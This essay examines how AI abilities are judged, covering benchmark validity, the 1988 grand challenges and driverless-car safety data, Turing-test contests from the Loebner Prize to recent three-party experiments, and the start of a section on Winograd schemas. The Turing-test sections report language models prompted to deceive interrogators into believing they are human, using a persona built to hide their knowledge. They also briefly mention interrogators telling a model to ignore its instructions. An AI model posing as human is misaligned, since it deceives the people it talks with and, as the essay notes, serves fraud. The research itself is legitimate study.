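A more direct check uses the scores themselves. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers have largely ignored the standards used for testing people. One standard is that a test should correlate with other tests as a theory of the ability predicts. For example, two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and should agree less with tests of knowledge.

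In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Rankings from reasoning tests often matched those from knowledge tests as closely as they matched one another. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

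They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test meant to measure social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias, so the test is probably misnamed. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

These results make it harder to interpret a reasoning score as a measure of reasoning in particular. They fit better with the idea of a single general ability, which would also make different tests agree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out the effect of such an ability.

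### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the scores can point out that people use shortcuts too, and argue that if a shortcut disqualifies a machine, it should also disqualify a person. Geirhos and colleagues imagine two history students. Alice tries to understand the subject, while Bob memorises the chapter. Bob may well do better on a multiple-choice exam.

It should, at least as far as understanding history is concerned, and teachers who set essay questions are trying to catch students like Bob. The comparison shows that exams can mislead about people too, but that doesn't make them more reliable for machines. People also recognise objects faster in familiar settings, but the performance of the image-recognition networks that Geirhos and colleagues discuss dropped much more when the setting was missing. Researchers can measure this dependence by removing the cue and seeing how much of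 the performance remains, which in the horse's case was almost none.

Another reply is that the objection is empty unless the critics name a result that would change their minds. Dreyfus did so after Paul Armer, who was optimistic about AI, asked for a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time. Dreyfus offered several, including using natural language and recognising varied and distorted patterns, and insisted that no digital computer would manage them. This was a testable prediction, and it failed, because today's language models run on digital computers. Levesque, with his pronoun puzzles, and Chollet, with a definition of intelligence based on learning new skills, also tried to say in advance what would count.

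Geirhos and colleagues propose that a good test should differ systematically from the training data, have a clear intended solution, and be hard for most current models. The last condition makes sense for researchers with limited time, who learn little from tests that every model passes. But it would be an unfair standard for having an ability, because each test would stop counting as soon as most models could pass it. Critics who want to avoid the charge that their view is empty should keep the first two conditions and accept a pass as evidence of the ability.

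The most serious reply to this view rests on many tests together. A general system was not built for any one test, so it is unlikely to pass each one by a separate trick. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that many flawed tests of mathematics together can give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them. Its statistical method, which allows for both model size and measurement error, predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation better than an existing method did.

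Pooling, like the rest of the cumulative argument, is weaker if the tests share a flaw, and the finding about answer formats suggests that some do. The thesis also found that the main factor behind the scores in a standard analysis was probably a stand-in for model size. Larger models may be more able, so there could still be a general ability, but agreement between tests is not enough to establish one.

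A better check is how well systems do the work that the test is supposed to represent. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Alaa and colleagues found that high scores on medical exams did not predict how well the models they tested performed on real clinical records. If exam scores do predict the clinical results of newer models, critics who relied on this finding will have to give it up.

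## The view that challenges are tools for research, and what became of the 1988 list

Those who see grand challenges as tools for research think one is worth setting if it draws people and money to a hard problem and lets outsiders see who succeeded, whether or not the winning system is intelligent. In a comment included in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021), the AI researcher Francesca Rossi wrote that the path to the result often matters more than the result, because researchers can reuse what they learn on the way.

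Arguments about shortcuts and look-up tables hardly affect this view. But if it is right, challenges should have sped up research, and people should have been able to tell whether anyone had met them.

### The common task method

The most influential version of the idea came out of a funding crisis. In the 1960s John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition. He complained that speech researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything from them. According to the computational linguist Mark Liberman, the United States funded no research in either field from 1975 to 1986. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, then restarted the funding under a plan based on testing. Raji and colleagues also credit Fred Jelinek of IBM, who had been promoting shared evaluation since the mid-1980s.

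Researchers now call the plan the common task framework. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) gives the three parts that the statistician David Donoho identified:

- a public set of training examples with the right answers attached
- competitors who all try to learn a rule for predicting those answers
- a referee who scores the rules they submit

In speech recognition, for example, every team trains its program on the same recordings and transcripts. The referee then tests the programs on different recordings and counts their mistakes. A team cannot choose easy recordings, define success for itself or mark its own work. In Wayne's programme the referee was the US standards agency, now called NIST.

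At first, many speech researchers disliked being tested twice a year, and Liberman recalls them comparing it to being back in first grade. But they were soon testing their own programs every hour, because they could see from a quick, reliable score which changes helped. Some groups took part without any funding.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the same principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters. It describes how a method for deciding what to fund became the main way that machine learning researchers judge one another's work, so that a new algorithm now usually has to beat the best existing score. When DARPA adopted the method, it chose concrete learning problems over grand claims about solving general intelligence. Anyone who now cites a benchmark score as evidence of general intelligence is using the method for something its founders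 deliberately avoided.

### Cohen's criteria for a good challenge

In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen asked what makes a challenge useful to researchers. He began with the Turing test, which hardly anyone in AI was trying to pass. It was too far beyond what programs could do, and a failed attempt did not show what to fix.

Cohen wanted a long-term goal that anyone can understand, approached through a series of tasks that are each slightly too hard for current systems. Organisers should hold the contest often and make the tasks harder as entrants improve. Scoring should be simple, objective and, if possible, automatic, and it should show entrants exactly what went wrong. Cohen noted that work on machine translation sped up once researchers could score translations by computer, sometimes daily. Entry should also be cheap, and teams should share their technology so that newcomers can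 start from the previous year's best system.

His model was robot soccer. Its organisers aim for robots to beat the human world champions within fifty years, but they held the first tabletop games on a ping-pong table, so nobody had to build a special pitch.

Cohen expected little argument about any of this, but he was less sure that people would accept his criterion that a challenge should tolerate poor performance and insist on breadth. He dismissed brilliant chess programs as history, but thought a program that could play any two-player strategy game, even badly, would be a good start. This criterion conflicts with the common task method, which works best when the task is narrow enough to score automatically. Cohen and DARPA agreed that a challenge need not provide evidence about whether machines think.

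### Reddy's list after thirty years

In *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Reddy (1988) set out challenges for the next thirty years. He was president of what was then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Mani reviewed the challenges in 2021, shortly after that period ended. The table gives Mani's verdicts beside each challenge's current status.

| Challenge | What Reddy asked for | Verdict in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
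|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A machine that beats the world champion | Completed | Met in 1997 |
| Mathematics | A major discovery | Minor discoveries completed | Met by OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Translating telephone | Live conversation between people who speak different languages | Mostly done | In everyday use, with no agreed pass mark |
| Accident-avoiding car | A cut of 80% to 90% in the rate of road deaths | More than half the journey complete | US rate down 53% by 2025; driverless taxis in several cities |
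| Learning from a book | Reading a first-year physics textbook and answering questions on its chapters | Moderate progress | Such questions are now easy for machines; learning from the book itself is harder to show |
| Learning by watching | Assembling an appliance after watching a mechanic do it | Moderate progress | No agreed test |
| Self-replicating factory | A small set of tools that makes almost all of a factory's parts from local materials | A modicum of progress | Not met |

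The translation challenge was loosely worded and set no pass mark, so Mani could fairly call it both arguably complete and "nearly complete" in the same passage. At the time, Google's interpreter mode covered 44 languages, but translation systems could still fail on metaphors, slang and doctors' spoken notes.

In his 2019 lecture *Grand Challenges in AI*, Reddy set a much stricter goal of translating between any two of the top 100 languages, in text and in speech, with less than 5% error. A hundred languages make 4,950 pairs, and the system has to translate each pair in both directions. By the time of Mani's review, Facebook had a model that could attempt any pair of 100 languages, so the number of languages was no longer the obstacle. But the goal is still incomplete, because the 5% limit means little until somebody decides how to count errors. A translator can get a word slightly wrong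 without harm, or drop a "not" and reverse the meaning.

In the same lecture, Reddy declared the textbook challenge met. He cited the Allen Institute's score on the New York eighth-grade science exam, a score that counted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Reddy had asked for first-year physics, so he accepted an easier test than the one he had set.

Today's language models can answer far harder physics questions, but they have trained on enormous amounts of text, so a correct answer does not show that they learned it from the chapter they were given. A fairer test would use a textbook about something new, perhaps an invented physics with its own laws, and compare a model's answers with and without the book to measure what it learned by reading.

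Mani grouped learning from a book and learning by watching under the heading "self-organizing systems" and judged them together. Some of the progress cited there has little to do with either task, including xenobots (tiny living machines that researchers assembled from cells) and algorithms inspired by swarms of bees. Because the heading was so broad, Mani could report moderate progress without describing any machine that had done what Reddy asked.

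The factory is the clearest failure. Reddy had space manufacturing in mind, where launching a few tools would be far cheaper than launching a whole factory. The closest effort in the review is a NASA contest for software to guide a team of virtual robots searching a simulated Moon for ice and other resources. Mani called progress slow, and Reddy still listed "self-reproducing robots" as unfinished in 2019.

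### DARPA's races

Driving had both a numerical goal and a famous series of prizes. Researchers had made some progress before the prizes. In the 1990s Navlab 5, a specially equipped car from Carnegie Mellon University, completed what Mani calls the first coast-to-coast drive in the United States.

DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles in 2004. No team finished the route, and DARPA declared no winner. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile off-road course. Stanford's car, Stanley, won the $2 million first prize, and Carnegie Mellon's entries came second and third. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a 60-mile urban course, where the vehicles had to merge into traffic and obey the rules of the road. Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize that year with a converted Chevy Tahoe.

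These races were very well designed as research contests and met most of Cohen's criteria. Anyone could understand the goal and see who had crossed the finish line. The first course was too hard, but not hopelessly so, and DARPA made the task harder once teams could do it. However, entry was not cheap, and a vehicle that could cross a desert was still far from one that could drive everywhere.

Reddy went further and said that the accident-avoiding car was "decided in 2005". By his own standard that can't be right, because he had asked for a large fall in the rate of road deaths. An off-road race is also weak evidence that a car can avoid a child who runs into the street. DARPA evidently considered city driving a separate problem, since it held another race to test it.

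Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix, thirteen years after the urban race. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software detected something in its path but failed to classify it as a person, and the human supervisor was distracted.

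### Road deaths and driverless cars

Mani reports that US road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 2.32 in 1988 to 1.13 in 2018, a drop of 51%. The rate was little changed in 2025, at 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), which estimated 36,640 deaths for the year. Reddy's goal would require a rate between 0.23 and 0.46, or roughly 7,700 to 15,500 deaths at 2025 mileage.

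The recent improvement mostly reverses an earlier rise. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2014 rate at 1.08, slightly below last year's. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, the same as in the first quarter of 2014. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, finds that the rate fell by 64% between 1975 and 2024, so even over a much longer period the fall is short of Reddy's target.

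The national rate is also a poor measure of what AI has achieved. Mani credits electronic stability control and driver-assistance features with some of the fall since 1988, but also lists airbags, greater use of seat belts and fewer alcohol-related deaths. A country could reach Reddy's target through better roads and less drunk driving, while even a perfect driverless car would not reach it if few people used one. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year.

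It is better to judge the cars against people driving in the same places. By Waymo's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. In that second group, the cars had about 3 crashes where people would have had about 58.

That 95% exceeds Reddy's figure, but it combines deaths with serious injuries, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly three deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Cars no safer than average would therefore have about a one-in-twenty chance of covering that distance without a death. City streets differ from the country's other roads, so the expected number could be higher or lower, but it would still be small.

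Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and its cities get little snow. The human drivers in it include drunk and exhausted ones. Including them is right for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent today, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police. Crashes of this second kind were 76% less frequent in Phoenix and 35% less frequent in San Francisco, but 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small.

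The agreement on injuries is strong evidence that these cars are safer than the average driver in the places where they operate. The check was not fully independent, because IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo volunteers. Other companies report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash. The researchers also had to clean the crash reports, removing hundreds of duplicates and then cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

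In 2005 a spectator could see which cars had finished the course. Today's cars are far better, but the public has no common data for comparing them. Requiring every company to publish its driverless mileage would provide much of that data, and would probably do more to advance the accident-avoiding car than another prize.

### Did clear terms settle the matter?

Chess and the DARPA races support the idea that precise terms prevent disputes. So do the assembly challenge and the translating telephone, whose loose terms let people reach different verdicts on the same evidence. But the car challenge had the most precise number on Reddy's list, and whether it has been met is still unsettled. The number described a whole country's roads, so no single machine could meet it, and Reddy turned to a race that a single machine could win. The terms of the textbook challenge were also fairly precise until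 Reddy accepted a different exam.

Mathematics is an exception in the other direction. "Major" is a vague word, and people might have argued for years about whether a modest theorem qualified. The solution to a famous problem clearly did, because mathematicians had long agreed that the problem was important.

Precise wording therefore helps only if somebody runs the test it describes. It helps most when one public event can decide the outcome, such as a chess match or a race. Mani's own list for the 2020s, like Reddy's, mixes precise goals with vague ones. One item is a nursing home where robots and smart devices provide 90% of the residents' care, a share that an inspector could at least try to measure. Another is an assistant that saves people money on their bills, with no amount stated.

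### Did the prizes cause the progress?

The strongest evidence that a challenge caused progress comes from speech recognition and machine translation. Liberman argues that after Pierce's attacks, no other kind of programme could have won government money in the United States. If he is right, the tests both measured much of the research that led to translating telephones and secured its funding. However, Liberman was a participant, and computers were getting much faster over the same years. Still, his account explains both why the money returned and why researchers kept using the tests after funding no longer depended on them.

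The case for the DARPA races as research tools is good but less complete. The number of finishers rose from none to five within a year, which suggests that the first race concentrated a great deal of effort. The technology could also have been nearly ready, as Navlab's earlier drive may indicate. Thrun's move to Google is better evidence, because it connects a winning team directly to the taxis on the road today. Nobody knows how much later those taxis would have arrived without the races. Two prizes of $2 million could not have paid for the many years of development that followed.

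The Fredkin Prize, which went to Deep Blue's designers for beating a reigning world chess champion, seems to have marked when the goal was reached more than it drove the research. A company as large as IBM had other reasons to want that win. OpenAI also did not need Reddy's list to take an interest in famous mathematical problems.

Progress on the 1988 list was greatest where somebody had set up a regular test or a prize, and smallest on the appliance and the factory. This fits the view that challenges are useful tools, but sponsors also prefer problems that they expect people to solve, so the prospect of progress may have attracted the tests and prizes. The unfinished tasks also require machines that handle physical objects, which may be harder. NASA's contest had a sponsor and a defined task, and progress was still slow, which is some reason not to expect too much of prizes.

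Mani suggests that researchers left so much of the list unfinished because they concentrated on well-defined tasks in single domains. The common task method favours such tasks, so its success may have partly held back work on the broad abilities that Cohen wanted. Steve Cross, another commentator in Mani's review, blames the funders. He says that they often talk about grand challenges but have ended up paying for low-risk projects by single investigators. If he is right, much of Reddy's list never received the concentrated effort that a grand challenge is supposed to attract, so its unfinished items are weak evidence of what such an effort could do.

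## Whether anyone can say that the Turing test was passed

Alan Turing never appointed a judge for his test or set a pass mark, so everyone who has run the test has had to choose both. As a result, people have repeatedly claimed that a machine has passed for the first time. The winner of a 1991 contest advertised his program as the first to pass. In 2014, the organisers of an event in London announced that a different program had passed. In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had passed.

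### What Turing proposed

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with one about a party game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place.

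This criterion compares the machine's success rate with a man's. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30% of games, a machine that misleads them in 30% has done as well as he did, even though they are still right 70% of the time. If the men succeed in 45% of games, a machine at 30% has failed. Applying the criterion therefore requires running the game with people too. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) sets out a protocol that does so, but the better-known contests skipped this step.

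Turing left other details of the game open. Later in the same paper the machine competes against a man, and in 1952 he described a version with only one contestant. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) takes these variations as a sign that Turing meant the game to illustrate an argument, not to be an end in itself. His wording supports that reading, since he asked whether "imaginable" computers would do well, not whether any existing one would.

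Elsewhere in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Later organisers subtracted this figure from 100% to get a pass mark of 30%. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and not part of the criterion. A machine that only just fulfilled it would still be identified correctly in most games.

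Turing also considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so a machine might think and still be bad at passing for a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. He therefore treated a pass as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. Playing well might involve imitating human slowness and error. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the contestant answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

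### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner's contest, first held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, was billed as the first real Turing test. Its committee knew no program of the time could manage an open conversation, so it limited each contestant to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The ten judges, members of the public recruited through a newspaper advertisement, spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. They ranked all eight from least to most human and marked the point in the ranking where they thought the people began.

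Shieber reported that the judges took a program for a person eight times out of a possible 60 (*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, 1994). Joseph Weintraub's program accounted for five of the eight. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and it often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns swapped. On most topics such replies would have been obvious failures, but here a judge could take them for whimsy.

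Shieber, who had served as a referee, called this strategy "PARRY's finesse". PARRY was an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its conversations did no better than chance at telling it from real patients, who also gave unresponsive answers. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, mocked that result by proposing a simulated patient that never replied and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

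The judges made mistakes about people too. According to Shieber, three of them classed Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, as a computer. At least one did so because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

Shieber thought the prize had no clear purpose and had come much too early. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in twelve months, so the next entrants build bigger springs, and after 25 years the committee reports that flight has made little progress. He contrasted this with a real prize, established by the industrialist Henry Kremer in 1959, for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight. That task was just beyond the technology of the day, and a team won the prize in 1977.

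Shieber also argued that restricting the topic ruined the logic of the test, because passing for a person on any subject at all might require intelligence, but passing for one on dry martinis, another of the 1991 topics, does not. The second contest had three programs instead of six, and Weintraub won again. The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* quotes "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", an article Jason Hutchens wrote after programming the 1996 winner.

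### Eugene Goostman

The 2014 claim was about Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute typed conversations. Ten of 30 judges, or 33%, mistook Eugene for a human.

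One of its developers, Vladimir Veselov, explained that Eugene could claim to know anything, but that "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". PARRY had used the same trick with a less likeable character. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the criticism that the boy's identity masked the program's odd responses. Business Insider India's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, but refused to count this result.

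Eugene passed only narrowly, even by Reading's own rule. If it had convinced one fewer judge, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed. Reading also tested five programs on 30 judges each. If every program had only a 25% chance of fooling any given judge, each would have about a 20% chance of fooling ten or more, and there would be about a 67% chance that at least one of the five passed, even though none deserved to. Weintraub's program had fooled half of its judges 23 years earlier, in slightly longer conversations, although on a restricted topic.

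### The three-party experiments

The best evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who began at the University of California San Diego with a simpler, two-party test. Each participant talked to one partner and said whether it was a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) found that it did so in 54%. Real people passed for human in only 66% of games in the first study and 67% in the second, and ELIZA passed in 22% in both.

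In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to the three-party format. An interrogator used a split screen to message a person and a machine at the same time, and after at most five minutes had to choose which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human contestant. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

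The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt introduced the Turing test, set the goal of convincing the interrogator that the model was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also asked the model to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in under five words and doesn't know much about the world. The researchers had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and chosen the combinations that worked best.

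The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

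A score of 50% means that interrogators did no better than guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person. ELIZA served as a check, because inattentive interrogators would also have produced scores near 50%. Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine about three-quarters of the time, so most of them were evidently paying attention.

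### What 33% and 73% measure

Reading's 33% is the share of judges who took Eugene for a human. The judges also talked to real people, but Reading's announcement does not give the share who took those people for human. Without that figure the 33% is hard to interpret, because judges who are suspicious of everybody will also reject many real people. The percentages therefore don't show that GPT-4.5 did a little over twice as well as Eugene.

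The two kinds of score are related. Suppose judges give a separate verdict on each partner, calling the machine human with probability *m* and the person human with probability *h*. If they must then choose which of the two is human, and toss a coin when their verdicts are the same, they will pick the machine with probability 1/2 + (*m* − *h*)/2.

In 2024, judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time (*m* = 0.54) and real people for human 67% of the time (*h* = 0.67), which gives GPT-4 an equivalent score of 43.5%. It would therefore have lost to a real person more often than it won, even though most judges thought it was human. Eugene's equivalent score is 33% if Reading's judges accepted real people 67% of the time, but only 19% if they accepted them 95% of the time. It reaches 50% only if the judges rejected two-thirds of the real people. If the judges had to choose one partner from each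 pair, they found the real person twice as often as they missed, and Eugene's 33% can be compared directly with the 73% that GPT-4.5 scored against people.

The samples also differ in size. A result of 10 judges out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 51%, at the 95% confidence level. GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games, which gives a narrower range of 67% to 78%.

Jones and Bergen's data also show that 30% is a low threshold. Both models exceeded it without the persona, at 36% and 38%, while losing most of their games. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fell short by less than three points. Turing's forecast has therefore come true, about 25 years late, but he never predicted that people would be unable to tell a machine from a human. His actual criterion remains untested on these models, because Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man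 and a woman for comparison.

### Longer conversations and other judges

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) also includes a 15-minute version, because five minutes is short when divided between two partners. This version had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 played the 19-year-old and won 59% of its games. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

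The models still passed, but the extra time may have helped the interrogators. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's score fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but the fact that both scores fell hints at a real effect. GPT-5 has no five-minute score for comparison. Jones and Bergen say that conversations of an hour or more might be a harder test.

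Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran much longer games in Finland, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs greatly from formal Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

This is weaker evidence about long conversations than it looks. Participants were both judges and contestants, and they asked only about five questions on average. The pass mark was also low, since the model passed unless the judges did significantly better than chance. The 36 judges would have had to be right about twice as often as wrong to reach significance, so a machine that people could detect fairly well might have passed. The judges split nearly evenly, which is more convincing evidence than the formal pass.

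Critics also often object that the judges were untrained, and the experiments give this some support. Most interrogators in the five-minute studies made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The few who typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions were the most accurate. In Finland, judges who relied on slang and style were wrong more often than right, while those who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better.

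Practice might help people spot language models, but the evidence is mixed. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that people who knew more about the models, or had played more games, were better at spotting them. Their three-party experiments, however, found no consistent effect of knowledge or experience with chatbots. Participants in those experiments received no feedback after each round, so they had little chance to learn. The researchers suggest recruiting experts and offering incentives in future tests.

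The participants were reasonable stand-ins for the average interrogator in Turing's forecast, but a claim that nobody can tell a machine from a person needs to be tested on the people most likely to succeed. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier study in which a model had to pass for a rock climber. It got the slang and the facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen cite two three-party tests of older models, including the one in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, in which interrogators detected the machine more than 90% of the time.

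In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a far larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. It compared 37 AI systems with people on conversation and five other tasks, such as captioning images and naming the first word that comes to mind. Using 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests, they found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

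### The instructed persona

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost nearly two games in three, so one might credit the researchers who wrote the persona, rather than the model, with passing the test. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions. A language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would say it was an AI, and its developers could train it to behave like the 19-year-old without a prompt.

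That is a good answer to whether the machine passed, because nothing in Turing's game forbids preparation, but a less good one to what the model could do for itself. The basic prompt stated the goal plainly, and GPT-4.5 did not work out how to achieve it. The Finnish experiment partly addresses this problem. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, adding only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the person's.

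The persona resembles Eugene, another young person with an excuse for not knowing things. Eugene's age excused the gaps in the program's knowledge, whereas GPT-4.5's persona had to hide how much the model knew. Interrogators who identified the human by a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. The same reasoning had led some judges in 1991 to mistake Cynthia Clay for a computer because she knew so much.

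Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks cannot explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the other window. This is a fair point about programs like Weintraub's, which looked poor next to people, but it is less persuasive about slang and missing full stops. If interrogators expect an AI to be formal and wordy, a machine that avoids both may well beat a formal, wordy person. Jones and Bergen come close to conceding this when they say that the test measures how well a contestant fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They add that the human contestants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

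### Imitation and intelligence

The last objection is that a contest in imitation rewards deception. The scores support this, since in those games they did not reflect how much the systems could do. GPT-4.5's score doubled with the persona, although the model was the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could answer questions on thousands of subjects and ELIZA could only match a few patterns.

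Defenders can answer that Turing never treated failure as a sign of low intelligence. He held only that passing is enough to show intelligence, which is the step the behavioural argument needs. To refute him, critics would have to produce a plainly unintelligent machine that passes. PARRY and Weintraub's program come closest, but both relied on a restricted conversation, and ELIZA failed in an unrestricted one. Language models can't serve as the counterexample unless critics first assume that they lack intelligence, and supporters who cite them to vindicate the test have to assume the opposite.

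Jones and Bergen conclude more narrowly that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. In 1950 a machine's main giveaway might have been a lack of intelligence, but interrogators now look for other signs. Segersven and Henttonen similarly take the test to measure whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. On either account a pass matters in practice, because a machine that strangers take for a person could be very useful to a fraudster.

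By then, researchers who wanted a test of intelligence had mostly moved on from the Turing test. Hector Levesque had proposed his pronoun questions as a replacement. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article in *Science* says that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, and calls for measures that do not depend on imitating or replacing people.

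### The bet

One version of the test, used for a bet, does have judges, a pass mark and a deadline. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The loser's $20,000 goes to a charity the winner chooses.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules much stricter than those of any experiment so far. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, run the test as a committee with a third member they choose together.

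Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules still do not fix how many of them the computer has to pass, and the committee's decision on this could easily determine who wins. A computer exactly as convincing as the three people would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or slightly more because ties count in its favour. If the trials are independent, it would meet the ranking requirement at least once in three trials about seven times in eight, but in all three only about once in eight.

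After Reading's announcement in 2014, Kurzweil said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and forecasters there now give a machine an 85% chance of passing under the bet's rules before then.

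## Whether the winner used the ability: the Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. The machine answers multiple-choice questions about what pronouns refer to. It doesn't have to pretend to be human, and the test needs no judges because anyone with the answer key can mark the answers.

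### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known question asks what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Almost everyone says the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. People get both right because they know that an object doesn't fit when it is too large or the container is too small.

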